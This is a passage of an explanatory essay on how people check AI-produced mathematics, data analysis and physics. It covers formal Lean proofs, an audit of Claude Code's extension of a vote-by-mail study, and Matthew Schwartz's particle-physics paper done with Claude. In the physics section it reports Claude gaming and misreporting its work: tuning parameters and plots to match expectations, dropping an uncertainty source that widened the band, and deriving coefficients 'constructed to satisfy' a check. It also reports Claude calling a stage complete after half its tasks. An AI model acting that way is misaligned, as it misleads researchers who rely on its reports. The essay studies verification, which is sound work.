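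The readers also reworked the proof. The model had used many different primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. Reworking a proof is a stricter test than agreeing with each step, because someone who replaces part of an argument has to know what that part was for. Arul Shankar called the result a "very 'human' proof", and Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal without hesitation.

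Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not have the background to assess the details. When he first heard of the result, on a video call, he mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent that evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He had thought that a proof would need a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was also less surprised once he learned that the answer was a construction, and even less surprised when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own.

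The doubts in the companion paper are mostly about what the success means. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also thinks the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the model's proof. But nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without that proof.

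The wrong expectation kept some mathematicians from looking for a disproof. Gowers had given the problem a little thought but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Bloom writes that to succeed, a human would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, confidence that other number fields could help, and enough knowledge of class field theory to recognise that the tools existed. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

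A wrong expectation can also keep people from reading a correct proof. Suppose an expert thinks each claimed disproof has a 1% chance of being correct and needs 20 hours to read it. Finding a correct one would take 2,000 hours on average, so it is reasonable to decline, although declining every time would mean missing the correct one. OpenAI could get its proof read by asking Litt, but an unknown person would first have had to meet the criteria that experts use to decide what to read.

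### What experts look at before reading

In January 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a list of his own filters for deciding in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. Five of the signs concern the writing: the authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics; switch to phrases like "seems to work" by the end; ignore previous work; spend pages on standard material; or dwell on the practical and philosophical importance of the result. A sixth sign is that the authors have misunderstood the question.

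The other four signs concern the mathematics, and two of these are form checks in the strict sense. An argument that one kind of logic puzzle is hard must be wrong if it would apply equally to a kind known to be easy. A result that contradicts a proven impossibility theorem is also wrong. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a theorem, and later used it to reject papers without reading them. The last two signs, which take more judgement, are that the paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea and that its techniques seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson warns that a paper can show several signs and still be right, or show none and be wrong.

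The judgement that is hardest to write down is a feel for whether an approach is likely to work, which Terence Tao called a mathematical "sense of smell" in a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that people have this sense, but that he did not know how to give it to AI. He also said that AI proofs can look flawless, and that their errors are subtle but, once found, often too stupid for a human to have made. A reader who developed a sense of smell from years of seeing human mistakes may therefore miss these errors.

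The signs in the writing have suffered most. A crank who could not use TeX in 2008 can now have a language model produce a paper in perfect TeX with a sober introduction and a full bibliography. Cunningham has a small model of what this does to readers. A reader cares about the quality of a piece of work, q, but sees only

s = q + p,

where p is polish. As long as good work also tends to have good polish, s is a reliable guide to quality. To put numbers on this, suppose that quality and polish vary equally across papers and have a correlation of ρ. Then s accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation in quality. With a correlation of 0.8 that is 90%, and if AI makes polish available regardless of quality, so that the correlation falls to zero, it is 50%.

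Polish makes quality harder to judge when it varies for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which model an author used. Readers then have more reason to rely on the author's reputation, unless they can judge quality directly. Cunningham attributes the problem to every paper being highly polished, which isn't quite right, because if all papers had exactly the same polish, readers could subtract it and see quality perfectly.

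### Ten lemmas with known answers

An experiment in February 2026 showed how much work it still took to judge quality directly. In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians, including Andrew Blumberg, posed ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas of the kind a longer paper needs. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI.

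OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions and at first thought that six were probably correct. After outside mathematicians examined the attempts, it no longer considered one of those six probably correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia answered six questions and returned no solution to the other four. Most of the experts Google consulted judged all six answers correct, but the experts disagreed about the eighth question.

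Conditions for checking were favourable because the proofs were short and the people who had posed the questions knew the answers, so they could spot a wrong conclusion. But a correct proof can differ from the one its reader already has, so someone still had to read the steps to find out whether a proof with the right conclusion was valid.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

With a proof assistant such as Lean, nobody has to read the steps, because a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier theorems. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means.

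Formal checking also finds mistakes in human work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents translated a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory into 126,367 lines of Lean. The agents had to repair two side conditions in the published theorem and several errors in its intermediate estimates. The work took weeks of supervision instead of years of specialist labour.

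In notes to a public list of AI work on Erdős's problems, Tao warns that a formal proof can mislead by adding axioms, which amounts to assuming part of what it should prove, or by proving a misstated theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, gives an example of a misstatement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it would pass. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a proof of the easier theorem will pass.

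Buzzard therefore wants people to check four things before they trust AI-written Lean code. The formal statement should match the informal one, the code should compile, it should prove the formal statement, and it should not exploit a bug in the kernel. The last check matters because Lean's developers have had to fix a bug that made false proofs possible.

The first question can take a lot of work to answer. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and for some of the groups, Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, because a statement with the wrong list of groups would probably have been impossible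 to prove.

### Unique Games

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim in the theory of computation. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

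The proof came with Lean code, and a day later Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was "pretty sure" of it, although nobody seemed to understand it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It named earlier works without explaining why they could be used despite known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. These faults resemble those Aaronson had told readers to look for in 2008. A specialist relying only on his ten signs might well have put the paper aside.

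But the presence of Lean code is only a signal until someone checks what the code proves. Buzzard counted 290 results in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 groups of papers from the release, records that the code for Unique Games does cover the headline result. Xie did not compile any of the code, and OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". According to Buzzard, in mid-November nobody had yet run all the tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

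### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes, so a new one starts with very poor odds. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish.

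The statement, however, is short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Anyone who has met the Riemann hypothesis in a textbook can recognise it. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics, where experts had vetted it before Alpöge's proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude had no chance to change it to suit the proof.

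Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which answers Tao's worry about added ones. Sutherland also compared the Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, in case someone had altered a definition. Independently written programs then checked the exported proof, one in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another in a little over three minutes on 64.

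The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by Buzzard's four criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere with them.

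A proof written without AI was received differently. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. AI reduced the work of reading the proof, as Cunningham had predicted, but a mathematician still had to assess the objections.

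A Lean check also verifies only the Lean proof, though readers may assume that it covers the paper's written argument too. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. A reader learning the method from the paper would be relying on an argument that the computer had never checked.

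Few theorems have a statement as easy to check as Riemann's. In November OpenAI also submitted a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a framework for the forces between elementary particles, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five physicists reviewed it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the validity of the formal proof as the easy part, "which a computer settles". It was harder to tell whether the proven theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists knew the theory well enough to notice this, and they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

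## A vote-by-mail study extended by an AI agent

Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its axioms, but no program can confirm that a data analysis used the right data. On 3 January 2026 Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, released a paper that Claude Code had produced in under an hour. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs on the user's computer and can fetch data from the web. The paper repeated a 2020 study of voting by mail that Hall had co-written, and extended it with data from 2020, 2022 and 2024.

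Hall also commissioned an audit from Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA who had not worked on the project. Straus collected the new data and ran the analysis without AI, then read Claude's code line by line to explain any differences. Straus and Hall (2026) concluded in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that Claude did "a remarkably good job" on the main results and much worse on the analyses it designed itself. The main results were also where a checker had the most to compare Claude's work with.

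### Comparing changes between counties

In *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share*, Thompson, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps one party. They studied California, Utah and Washington, where counties adopted the policy at different times. Comparing states with and without the policy would have been misleading, because the states that adopted it already leaned Democratic.

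The method is called difference in differences. Suppose turnout in one county rises from 50% to 56% after it starts mailing ballots to everyone. In another county of the same state, which has not switched, turnout rises from 48% to 52%. The second county's rise of 4 points is an estimate of what would have happened in the first county anyway, which leaves 2 points as the effect of the policy. With 126 counties and many elections, a regression makes all such comparisons at once:

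Y = β × VBM + county effect + state-and-election effect + error.

Y is a county's turnout, or the Democratic share of its two-party vote. VBM is 1 if the county has adopted the policy (a "treated" county) and 0 if it has not. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the state-and-election effect accounts for anything that affected a whole state in a given election, such as a popular candidate. β is the estimate of interest, and a value of 0.02 means two percentage points.

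The method assumes that without the policy, all counties in a state would have changed in parallel. Thompson and colleagues found signs that this assumption was wrong, because the adopting counties were already moving towards the Democrats. When the researchers let each county follow its own straight-line trend, the estimated Democratic gain fell from nearly 3 points to 1.1. With curved ("quadratic") trends it fell to 0.7, which is the main vote-share estimate. The estimated rise in turnout was about 2 points in every version.

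### A replication with known answers

In Grossmann's podcast episode *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026), Hall said that the chat version of Claude had used the old paper and its files to draft the instructions. The instructions divided the project into modules. Claude Code had to test each module and report back before starting the next, and Hall did little more than tell it to continue.

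The first module reproduced the old results. An expected form cannot be more complete than it was here, because every estimate was already in print. Claude's estimates matched the published ones exactly, and so did Straus's. Comparing a dozen numbers takes minutes. The match is good evidence about the code, because Claude had translated the analysis from Stata, a statistics program, into Python, and different software often disagrees on such calculations. The economist Scott Cunningham (2026), in *Claude Code 31*, compared six packages for a single difference-in-differences method and got different numbers from the same data and specifications. (He is not the Tom Cunningham of the earlier sections.)

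A faulty program could still have passed. Claude had the published tables, so it could have printed the right numbers without computing them, or adjusted the calculation until it produced them, as an AI did with the plots in the physics calculation described in the next section. Straus ruled this out by running the regressions himself on the original data.

One number, the count of observations for vote share, differed from the published one. Claude and Straus both had 1,998, while Straus gives the published figure as 1,881. He suspects the statistics programs differ in whether they count observations that are alone in their group, a difference that would not affect the estimates.

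A match with a published number also cannot reveal a mistake in the published study, and it cannot check data that Claude had yet to collect. But it did narrow the search for errors, because if the code was right for the old elections, any new error had to come from the new data or from a choice that Claude made differently.

### What a plausible estimate concealed

Nobody knew the correct estimates for the extended period, but the earlier ones suggested what to expect. The table compares the earlier estimates with Claude's results and two versions of the audit. The first audit column uses the same definition of a treated county as Claude, and the second counts all of California as treated from 2020.

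| Estimate | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Audit, Claude's definition | Audit, all California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, no trends | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Vote share, linear trends | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Vote share, quadratic trends | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Vote-share observations | 1,998 | 2,376 | 2,609 | 2,609 |
| Turnout, no trends | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
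| Turnout, linear trends | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, quadratic trends | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Turnout observations | 1,240 | 1,492 | 1,647 | 1,647 |

For the main vote-share estimate, Claude reported 0.003 and the audit found 0.004. For turnout without trends, Claude reported 0.026 and the audit found 0.023. Someone without the audit could only have compared Claude's figures with the original estimates of 0.007 and 0.021, and would have found nothing alarming.

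But the new estimates were very unlikely to differ much from the old ones, because 1,998 of Claude's 2,376 vote-share observations (84%) were the old data. The original estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.013, so a wide range of answers would have looked plausible. For turnout with quadratic trends, Claude's estimate of 0.021 equals the original, while Straus's more complete data give 0.017, so judging the datasets by closeness to the original estimate would have meant choosing the worse one.

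Claude's data lacked whole races. The vote-share data have one row for each county in each race, so a count of rows can reveal this. Straus had 233 more rows than Claude, and the audit's list of races accounts for all of them:

| Races in only one dataset | Rows | Effect on the audit's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Utah: governor 2020 and 2024, senator 2024 (audit only) | 3 × 29 | +87 |
| Washington: governor 2020 and 2024, senator 2024 (audit only) | 3 × 39 | +117 |
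| California: recall vote on the governor, 2021 (audit only) | 1 × 58 | +58 |
| Utah: senator 2022 (Claude only) | 1 × 29 | −29 |
| Total | | 233 |

The six races for governor and senator in the first two lines are plain omissions, because the original study used such races. The other two lines reflect judgement. Straus included the recall and counted votes to remove the governor as Republican. Claude included a Utah Senate race that had no Democratic candidate and counted the independent, Evan McMullin, as a Democrat. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, a 2026 paper on automated replication, identifies similar unstated choices, about missing values, sample restrictions and transformed variables, as one reason others cannot reproduce results.

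A checker could have found the omissions without Straus's data. Under the original study's rules, the elections from 2020 to 2024 included three eligible races in California, six in Utah and six in Washington. (California's Senate races don't count, because its primary system can put two Democrats on the final ballot.) The extension should therefore have added

3 × 58 + 6 × 29 + 6 × 39 = 582 rows.

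Claude added 378 rows, which is 204 too few, exactly the number in the six missing races. Turnout rows are missing too. Turnout has one row per county per election year, so three election years in 126 counties make 378 rows, but Claude added 252, enough for only two years. It had the votes and population figures for 2022 but never calculated turnout for that year. It had defined turnout by the votes cast for president, whereas the original study used all ballots cast.

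Counting rows is a consistency check, and a wrong dataset can pass it. If Claude had left out two Utah races and added the California recall, the row count would have stayed the same, because Utah has 29 counties and California has 58. A separate count for each state, year and office would expose those errors. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, similarly advises breaking down totals in business figures from an AI agent by region or period, because a total can hide problems.

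The missing races did little damage to the estimates. Every county in Utah and Washington was already mailing ballots to all voters by 2020, so those races contained no new switches. Hall could not have judged from a row count whether the omission was harmful, but the count would have given him a reason to go back and look.

### When did California's counties switch?

In the original study, a California county counted as treated once it opted into the Voter's Choice Act, a state law under which it mailed every voter a ballot. Claude looked up when each county opted in and got 29 of 30 right. But during the pandemic, California passed another law that sent every voter in the state a ballot for the 2020 general election, and it later made this permanent. If "treated" means that every voter receives a ballot, all 58 counties have been treated since 2020, and the main vote-share estimate becomes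 0.009, three times what Claude reported.

No check of the output's form could have revealed this problem. Both definitions produce 2,609 rows in Straus's data and fill the treatment column with valid zeros and ones, and the estimates, 0.003 and 0.009, both lie within the original confidence interval. Redoing the whole analysis by hand from the same instructions would not have helped either, because Straus got 0.004 under Claude's definition. The checker's expectations came from a paper written before the law changed, and Claude's output met them, so only someone who knew about the new law could have caught the problem.

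Neither definition of treatment cleanly measures the effect of mailing ballots in the new period. Thompson and colleagues had defined treatment as a county opting into its state's programme, and Claude kept that definition. But after 2020 this compares counties under the Voter's Choice Act with counties that also mail everyone a ballot, so it no longer isolates the effect of mailing ballots. The other definition fits the original question but leaves no untreated counties for comparison from 2020 onwards. Hall told Grossmann that most research assistants would have done what Claude did, and that an exceptional one would have followed the instructions and also pointed out the problem.

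Claude got one date wrong. It recorded Imperial County as treated in 2024, but the county didn't vote to join the programme until July 2025. Straus made the same mistake at first because the California Secretary of State's website was unclear, and he corrected it only after reading a press release about the vote. Two people working independently can make the same error if they read the same confusing page, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A checker who compared Claude's list with the official website might have approved the wrong date.

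### Analyses nobody had done before

The instructions also asked for new analyses, which had no earlier estimates to compare against. The first was to test whether the policy's effect differed before and after 2018. Claude skipped this test and instead estimated effects separately for groups of counties that had adopted the act at different times, using only presidential races for vote share. It also dropped the county trends, although including them had cut the main estimate to a fraction of its original size.

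A table of further tests mixed many specifications without explaining them clearly. One test left out 2024, although the instructions had suggested leaving out 2020. Claude also made an event study, which tracks outcomes in the elections before and after a county switches. According to the paper, it covered only California counties that eventually adopted the act, but the code included elaborate steps to add counties that never did. Straus wrote that it would take more work to find out exactly what had happened.

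The instructions gave only part of the expected form. Anyone could compare the requested tests with those in the paper, but could not learn from the instructions what the results should be. Straus and Hall call the errors in this part "significantly more severe" than the others, but also write that the analyses may contain no glaring errors and are within the norm for political science papers. A reader who expected only a normal-looking paper would have had little reason to object.

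Straus ran the skipped test himself, and the results hint at the problem with the definition. With quadratic trends, the estimated effect on turnout is 2.3 points up to 2018 and 0.5 points afterwards. One would expect such a drop if the supposedly untreated counties had also started mailing ballots, though the pandemic could have contributed. For vote share, the reassuring whole-period estimate of 0.004 combines a Democratic gain of 0.9 points up to 2018 with a loss of 1.0 points afterwards.

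Finding all this cost far more than producing the paper. In his essay *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall estimates that Claude's work cost about $10, while a very skilled graduate student would have needed two days, at a cost of about $1,040, to do the extension by hand. Straus needed several days to verify Claude's work. Few users will pay for a line-by-line check at that price, so their results depend on which parts they choose to check.

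### Checking the steps or checking the data

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a software company make that choice. The participants thought aloud as they checked answers that OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early AI data assistant, had given to questions about real datasets. The assistant had made an error in eight of the ten main tasks.

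Participants often began with the procedure, reading the AI's explanation or code to find out what it had done. Once something looked wrong, they tended to turn to the data and check whether the values made sense. They needed both, because they opened the tables to see what a step in the code did and went back to the code to find out where a value came from.

Which approach takes less effort depends on the error. In one task, the assistant calculated percentages that added up to 100 across each row instead of down each column. Anyone who knows the correct form can find that error by adding up one column. In another task, someone wanted to know how many of the items bought in November had been returned. The assistant counted units, but the person meant different products. In the researchers' small example of this error, the assistant gets 5 and the right answer is 2. Both numbers are reasonable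 and the code matches its explanation, so a checker has to know what the person meant by "items".

The participants had a written description of the goal beside them throughout. Husain likewise tells users to confirm the definition of a figure such as net revenue, which may include or exclude returns and discounts, and to compare it with a trusted source. Straus also had a written definition, but a change in the law had made it out of date. He found the missing races by comparing data and the contradiction in the event study by reading code. He could not have found the California law by either method.

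### Teams that looked for errors

The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published studies, tested whether AI helps people do this. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, find errors in its code or data, and propose further tests.

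| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the first task, teams had screenshots of the results they were supposed to get, and people with ChatGPT did about as well as people without it. Teams had no such target when looking for errors, and the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a study's claims) as the teams without AI. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about.

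The organisers had chosen some studies because their code contained known errors, and had reproduced the selected results themselves before the events. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty numbers, so a successful reproduction is not evidence that a study is free of mistakes.

The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their low scores are weak evidence about current AI. The scores also reflect the rules, because people who were not allowed to read a study could not form expectations about it. Another limit of the experiment is that participants received co-authorship however well they did. Human-only teams may also have tried harder because they could not leave part of the responsibility to an AI.

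Later tests of newer agents measured how well they reproduced results rather than how well they found errors. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 papers that people had already reproduced, without showing the agents the results. The estimates of the three best agents had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. Hiding the results is useful because the agent cannot work backwards from them, while the checker can still compare the agent's estimates with them.

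Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. According to *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a summary of the results, Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. In a companion study, the same researchers asked the agents to confirm a given conclusion. Claude Code's verdicts changed substantially while its estimates stayed much the same, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have missed the change.

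Hall also asked other AI models to check his extension carefully, and as of February 2026 none had found the missing races or the wrong date for Imperial County. He thought a model might catch the date error if he told it to check the year for every county, but he did not want to steer it towards a mistake he already knew about.

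## A physics calculation whose plots were made to look right

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a research calculation in particle physics and write it up as a paper. In *Vibe Physics*, an essay published on Anthropic's website on 23 March 2026, Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. After three days he had a draft whose plots looked just as he expected, but when he read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted some of them to look that way.

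Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions. He never edited a file or pasted in a calculation of his own, though he allowed himself to paste in work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. He chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear end point. Nobody had published the answer, but he was confident he could do the calculation himself and check every step.

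He wrote the account himself. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, calls him "not exactly unbiased" and notes that the essay ends by recommending a paid subscription to Claude. This gives more reason to doubt the estimated speed-up than the list of failures, since the failures reflect badly on Claude.

### The cliff at three quarters

When an electron and a positron collide and annihilate, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, each of which turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Sometimes a gluon, the carrier of the strong nuclear force, comes out as well and makes a third jet. The C-parameter reduces the shape of all this to one number between 0 and 1. For particles of negligible mass,

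C = 3 × (sum over all pairs of EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ) / Q²,

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the energies of the two particles in a pair, θᵢⱼ is the angle between them, and Q is the total energy. Two jets flying apart back to back give 0, and particles spread evenly in all directions give 1.

With three particles, C cannot exceed 3/4. Their momenta must cancel, so they lie in a plane, and C is largest when the particles share the energy equally at angles of 120 degrees. Each of the three pairs then contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/12, for a sum of 1/4, and C is three times that sum, or 3/4. A higher value requires at least four particles whose momenta do not all lie in one plane.

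Physicists calculate how often each value of C occurs as a series of terms in powers of α_s, the strength of the strong force, which is about 0.118 at the relevant energy. The first term, from three particles, ends in a cliff: it has a definite height just below 3/4 and is zero just above. The second term shoots up to infinity on the far side of the cliff. If c = (8/3)(C − 3/4) measures the distance past it, the part that blows up, as a multiple of the cliff's height, is

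(α_s / 2π) × (17/3 ln²c + 47/6 ln c)

with five kinds of quark. At C = 0.7504 this "correction" is already about four times as tall as the cliff. The true distribution has neither a cliff nor a spike. Schwartz wanted Claude to add up the largest parts of every term in the series at once, a technique called resummation, which replaces both with a smooth slope known as a Sudakov shoulder.

So he knew roughly what the final plot should show before anyone had drawn it. The curve should meet the familiar curve at 3/4, fall away without a spike, and merge with the ordinary second-order result farther out. A band around it should show the uncertainty. Every correct plot would have this form, but many wrong plots would have it too.

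### Three days to a convincing draft

Every leading model failed when asked for the whole paper in a single request, so Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini draft a joint plan of 102 tasks. Claude worked through the tasks one at a time and kept a file of notes on each. It reported that the first stage was complete after doing 7 of its 14 tasks. It also ran EVENT2, an old program that simulates these collisions, and compared the simulation with the theory. Claude's first attempts had stray factors of 2, but after a few tries the two agreed very well. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written 20 pages with equations, plots and references.

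Then Schwartz read the draft. Some formulas differed from those in Claude's notes. He asked about a term containing ln 3 that looked wrong, and Claude conceded that it had been "just masking the problem". Claude had been tuning parameters to make curves agree instead of looking for the errors that made them differ.

Most of these mistakes were small, and Claude corrected them when told to. After a couple more days, Claude found no further errors when asked to look for them, and it produced a good-looking plot with an uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty, which physicists call hard, jet and soft. Claude had left out the hard uncertainty because it made the band too wide. It had also altered the curve to make it smoother.

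A reader could not have detected this from the plot. To draw an uncertainty band, physicists vary settings whose exact values are arbitrary, such as the energy at which one part of the calculation gives way to another, and shade the area between the highest and lowest curves. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), uses a grid of 495 combinations of four settings. Dropping one of the four can only narrow the band or leave it unchanged, and a narrow band looks like a precise prediction. A smoothed curve may also look closer to what a reader hopes for than the correct one does. The correct curve in the paper still has a small jump at 3/4, well inside its uncertainty, because the calculation isn't accurate enough to remove it.

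The most serious error was in the revised draft's factorization formula, on which the whole paper rests. The formula splits the prediction into a hard part for the initial collision, a jet part for each of the three jets, and a soft part for low-energy radiation. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first, because it "looked good and was natural". Such formulas look alike, and the one for heavy jet mass, a related measure of an event's shape, has the same layout and even the same hard part. But near its shoulder the C-parameter responds only to momentum out of the plane, so its formula needs different jet and soft parts. Schwartz took hours to work out that the jet part was wrong. When he told Claude to derive a new one from first principles, it did so and fixed the formula.

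The final plot looks much like the doctored one, so someone checking by eye would have accepted both.

### What the successful checks demanded

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run, although they are standard in the field. Each check took Claude about five minutes, and Schwartz thinks it might take an inexperienced student two weeks. Every check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code, and getting the results right took about a week.

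One check was the fixed-order limit. A resummed formula contains the ordinary series, so expanding it in powers of α_s must reproduce terms already calculated in other ways. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had calculated the two spiking terms in 1997, with coefficients 17/3 and 47/6, and EVENT2 supplied a numerical comparison. A related test is to switch off the resummation, which should return the ordinary result.

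Claude made even this test meaningless. In code for a more accurate version of the calculation, it had simplified the formula to the ordinary result multiplied by a suppression factor. Setting the factor to 1 would therefore always return the ordinary result, however wrong the factor might be everywhere else.

Another check, renormalization group invariance, concerns the energy μ at which the calculation divides into its parts. The choice of μ is a bookkeeping device, so the finished prediction must not depend on it. Each part does depend on μ, at a rate given by a number γ, and the rates have to balance:

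γ(hard) = γ(jet) + γ(soft).

With the paper's formulas, this comes to −28.12 = −40.57 + 12.45. If someone had instead used the jet parts for heavy jet mass, whose combined rate is −15.67, the right-hand side would be −3.22 and the check would fail.

It could still be made to pass. Changing the soft rate from 12.45 to −12.45 restores the balance, and if the prediction didn't look right afterwards, there would be other numbers to adjust. The fixed-order limit guards against this, because it combines the same rates differently. The coefficient of ln c is

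−(γ(jet) + 2γ(soft)) / 2.

The correct rates give 7.83, which is Catani and Webber's 47/6. The borrowed jet rate with the altered soft rate gives 20.28.

But there are now two conditions on two unknown rates, so anyone can solve for the rates without calculating either part. The solution would be correct and both checks would pass, but neither would test anything. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas expanded correctly, it produced documents with coefficients that were not in the paper, and one described coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition.

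For this reason the derivations from first principles mattered most. A fresh derivation corrected the draft's assertion that soft radiation raises C in simple proportion to its energy. The effect depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane. GPT solved the hardest integral for the soft part, and Claude worked the solution into the paper. The rate from the integral matched the one the balance requires, and this time the match was evidence, because nobody had used the balance to get the rate.

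Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed working. They caught errors, and he took agreement among the three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them correctly applied a common convention for removing infinities from such calculations, which left a stray log(4π).

The version of the paper dated 7 January 2026 also still contains a small mistake. It gives the formula for C as a sum over pairs with a factor of 3/2 in front instead of 3. For the symmetric three-particle event, this gives 3/8, but the next page proves that the answer is 3/4. Later sections use the right factor, so the mistake doesn't affect any results. The check takes one line, but nobody caught the mistake while Claude went through 110 drafts.

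### When the producer knows the test

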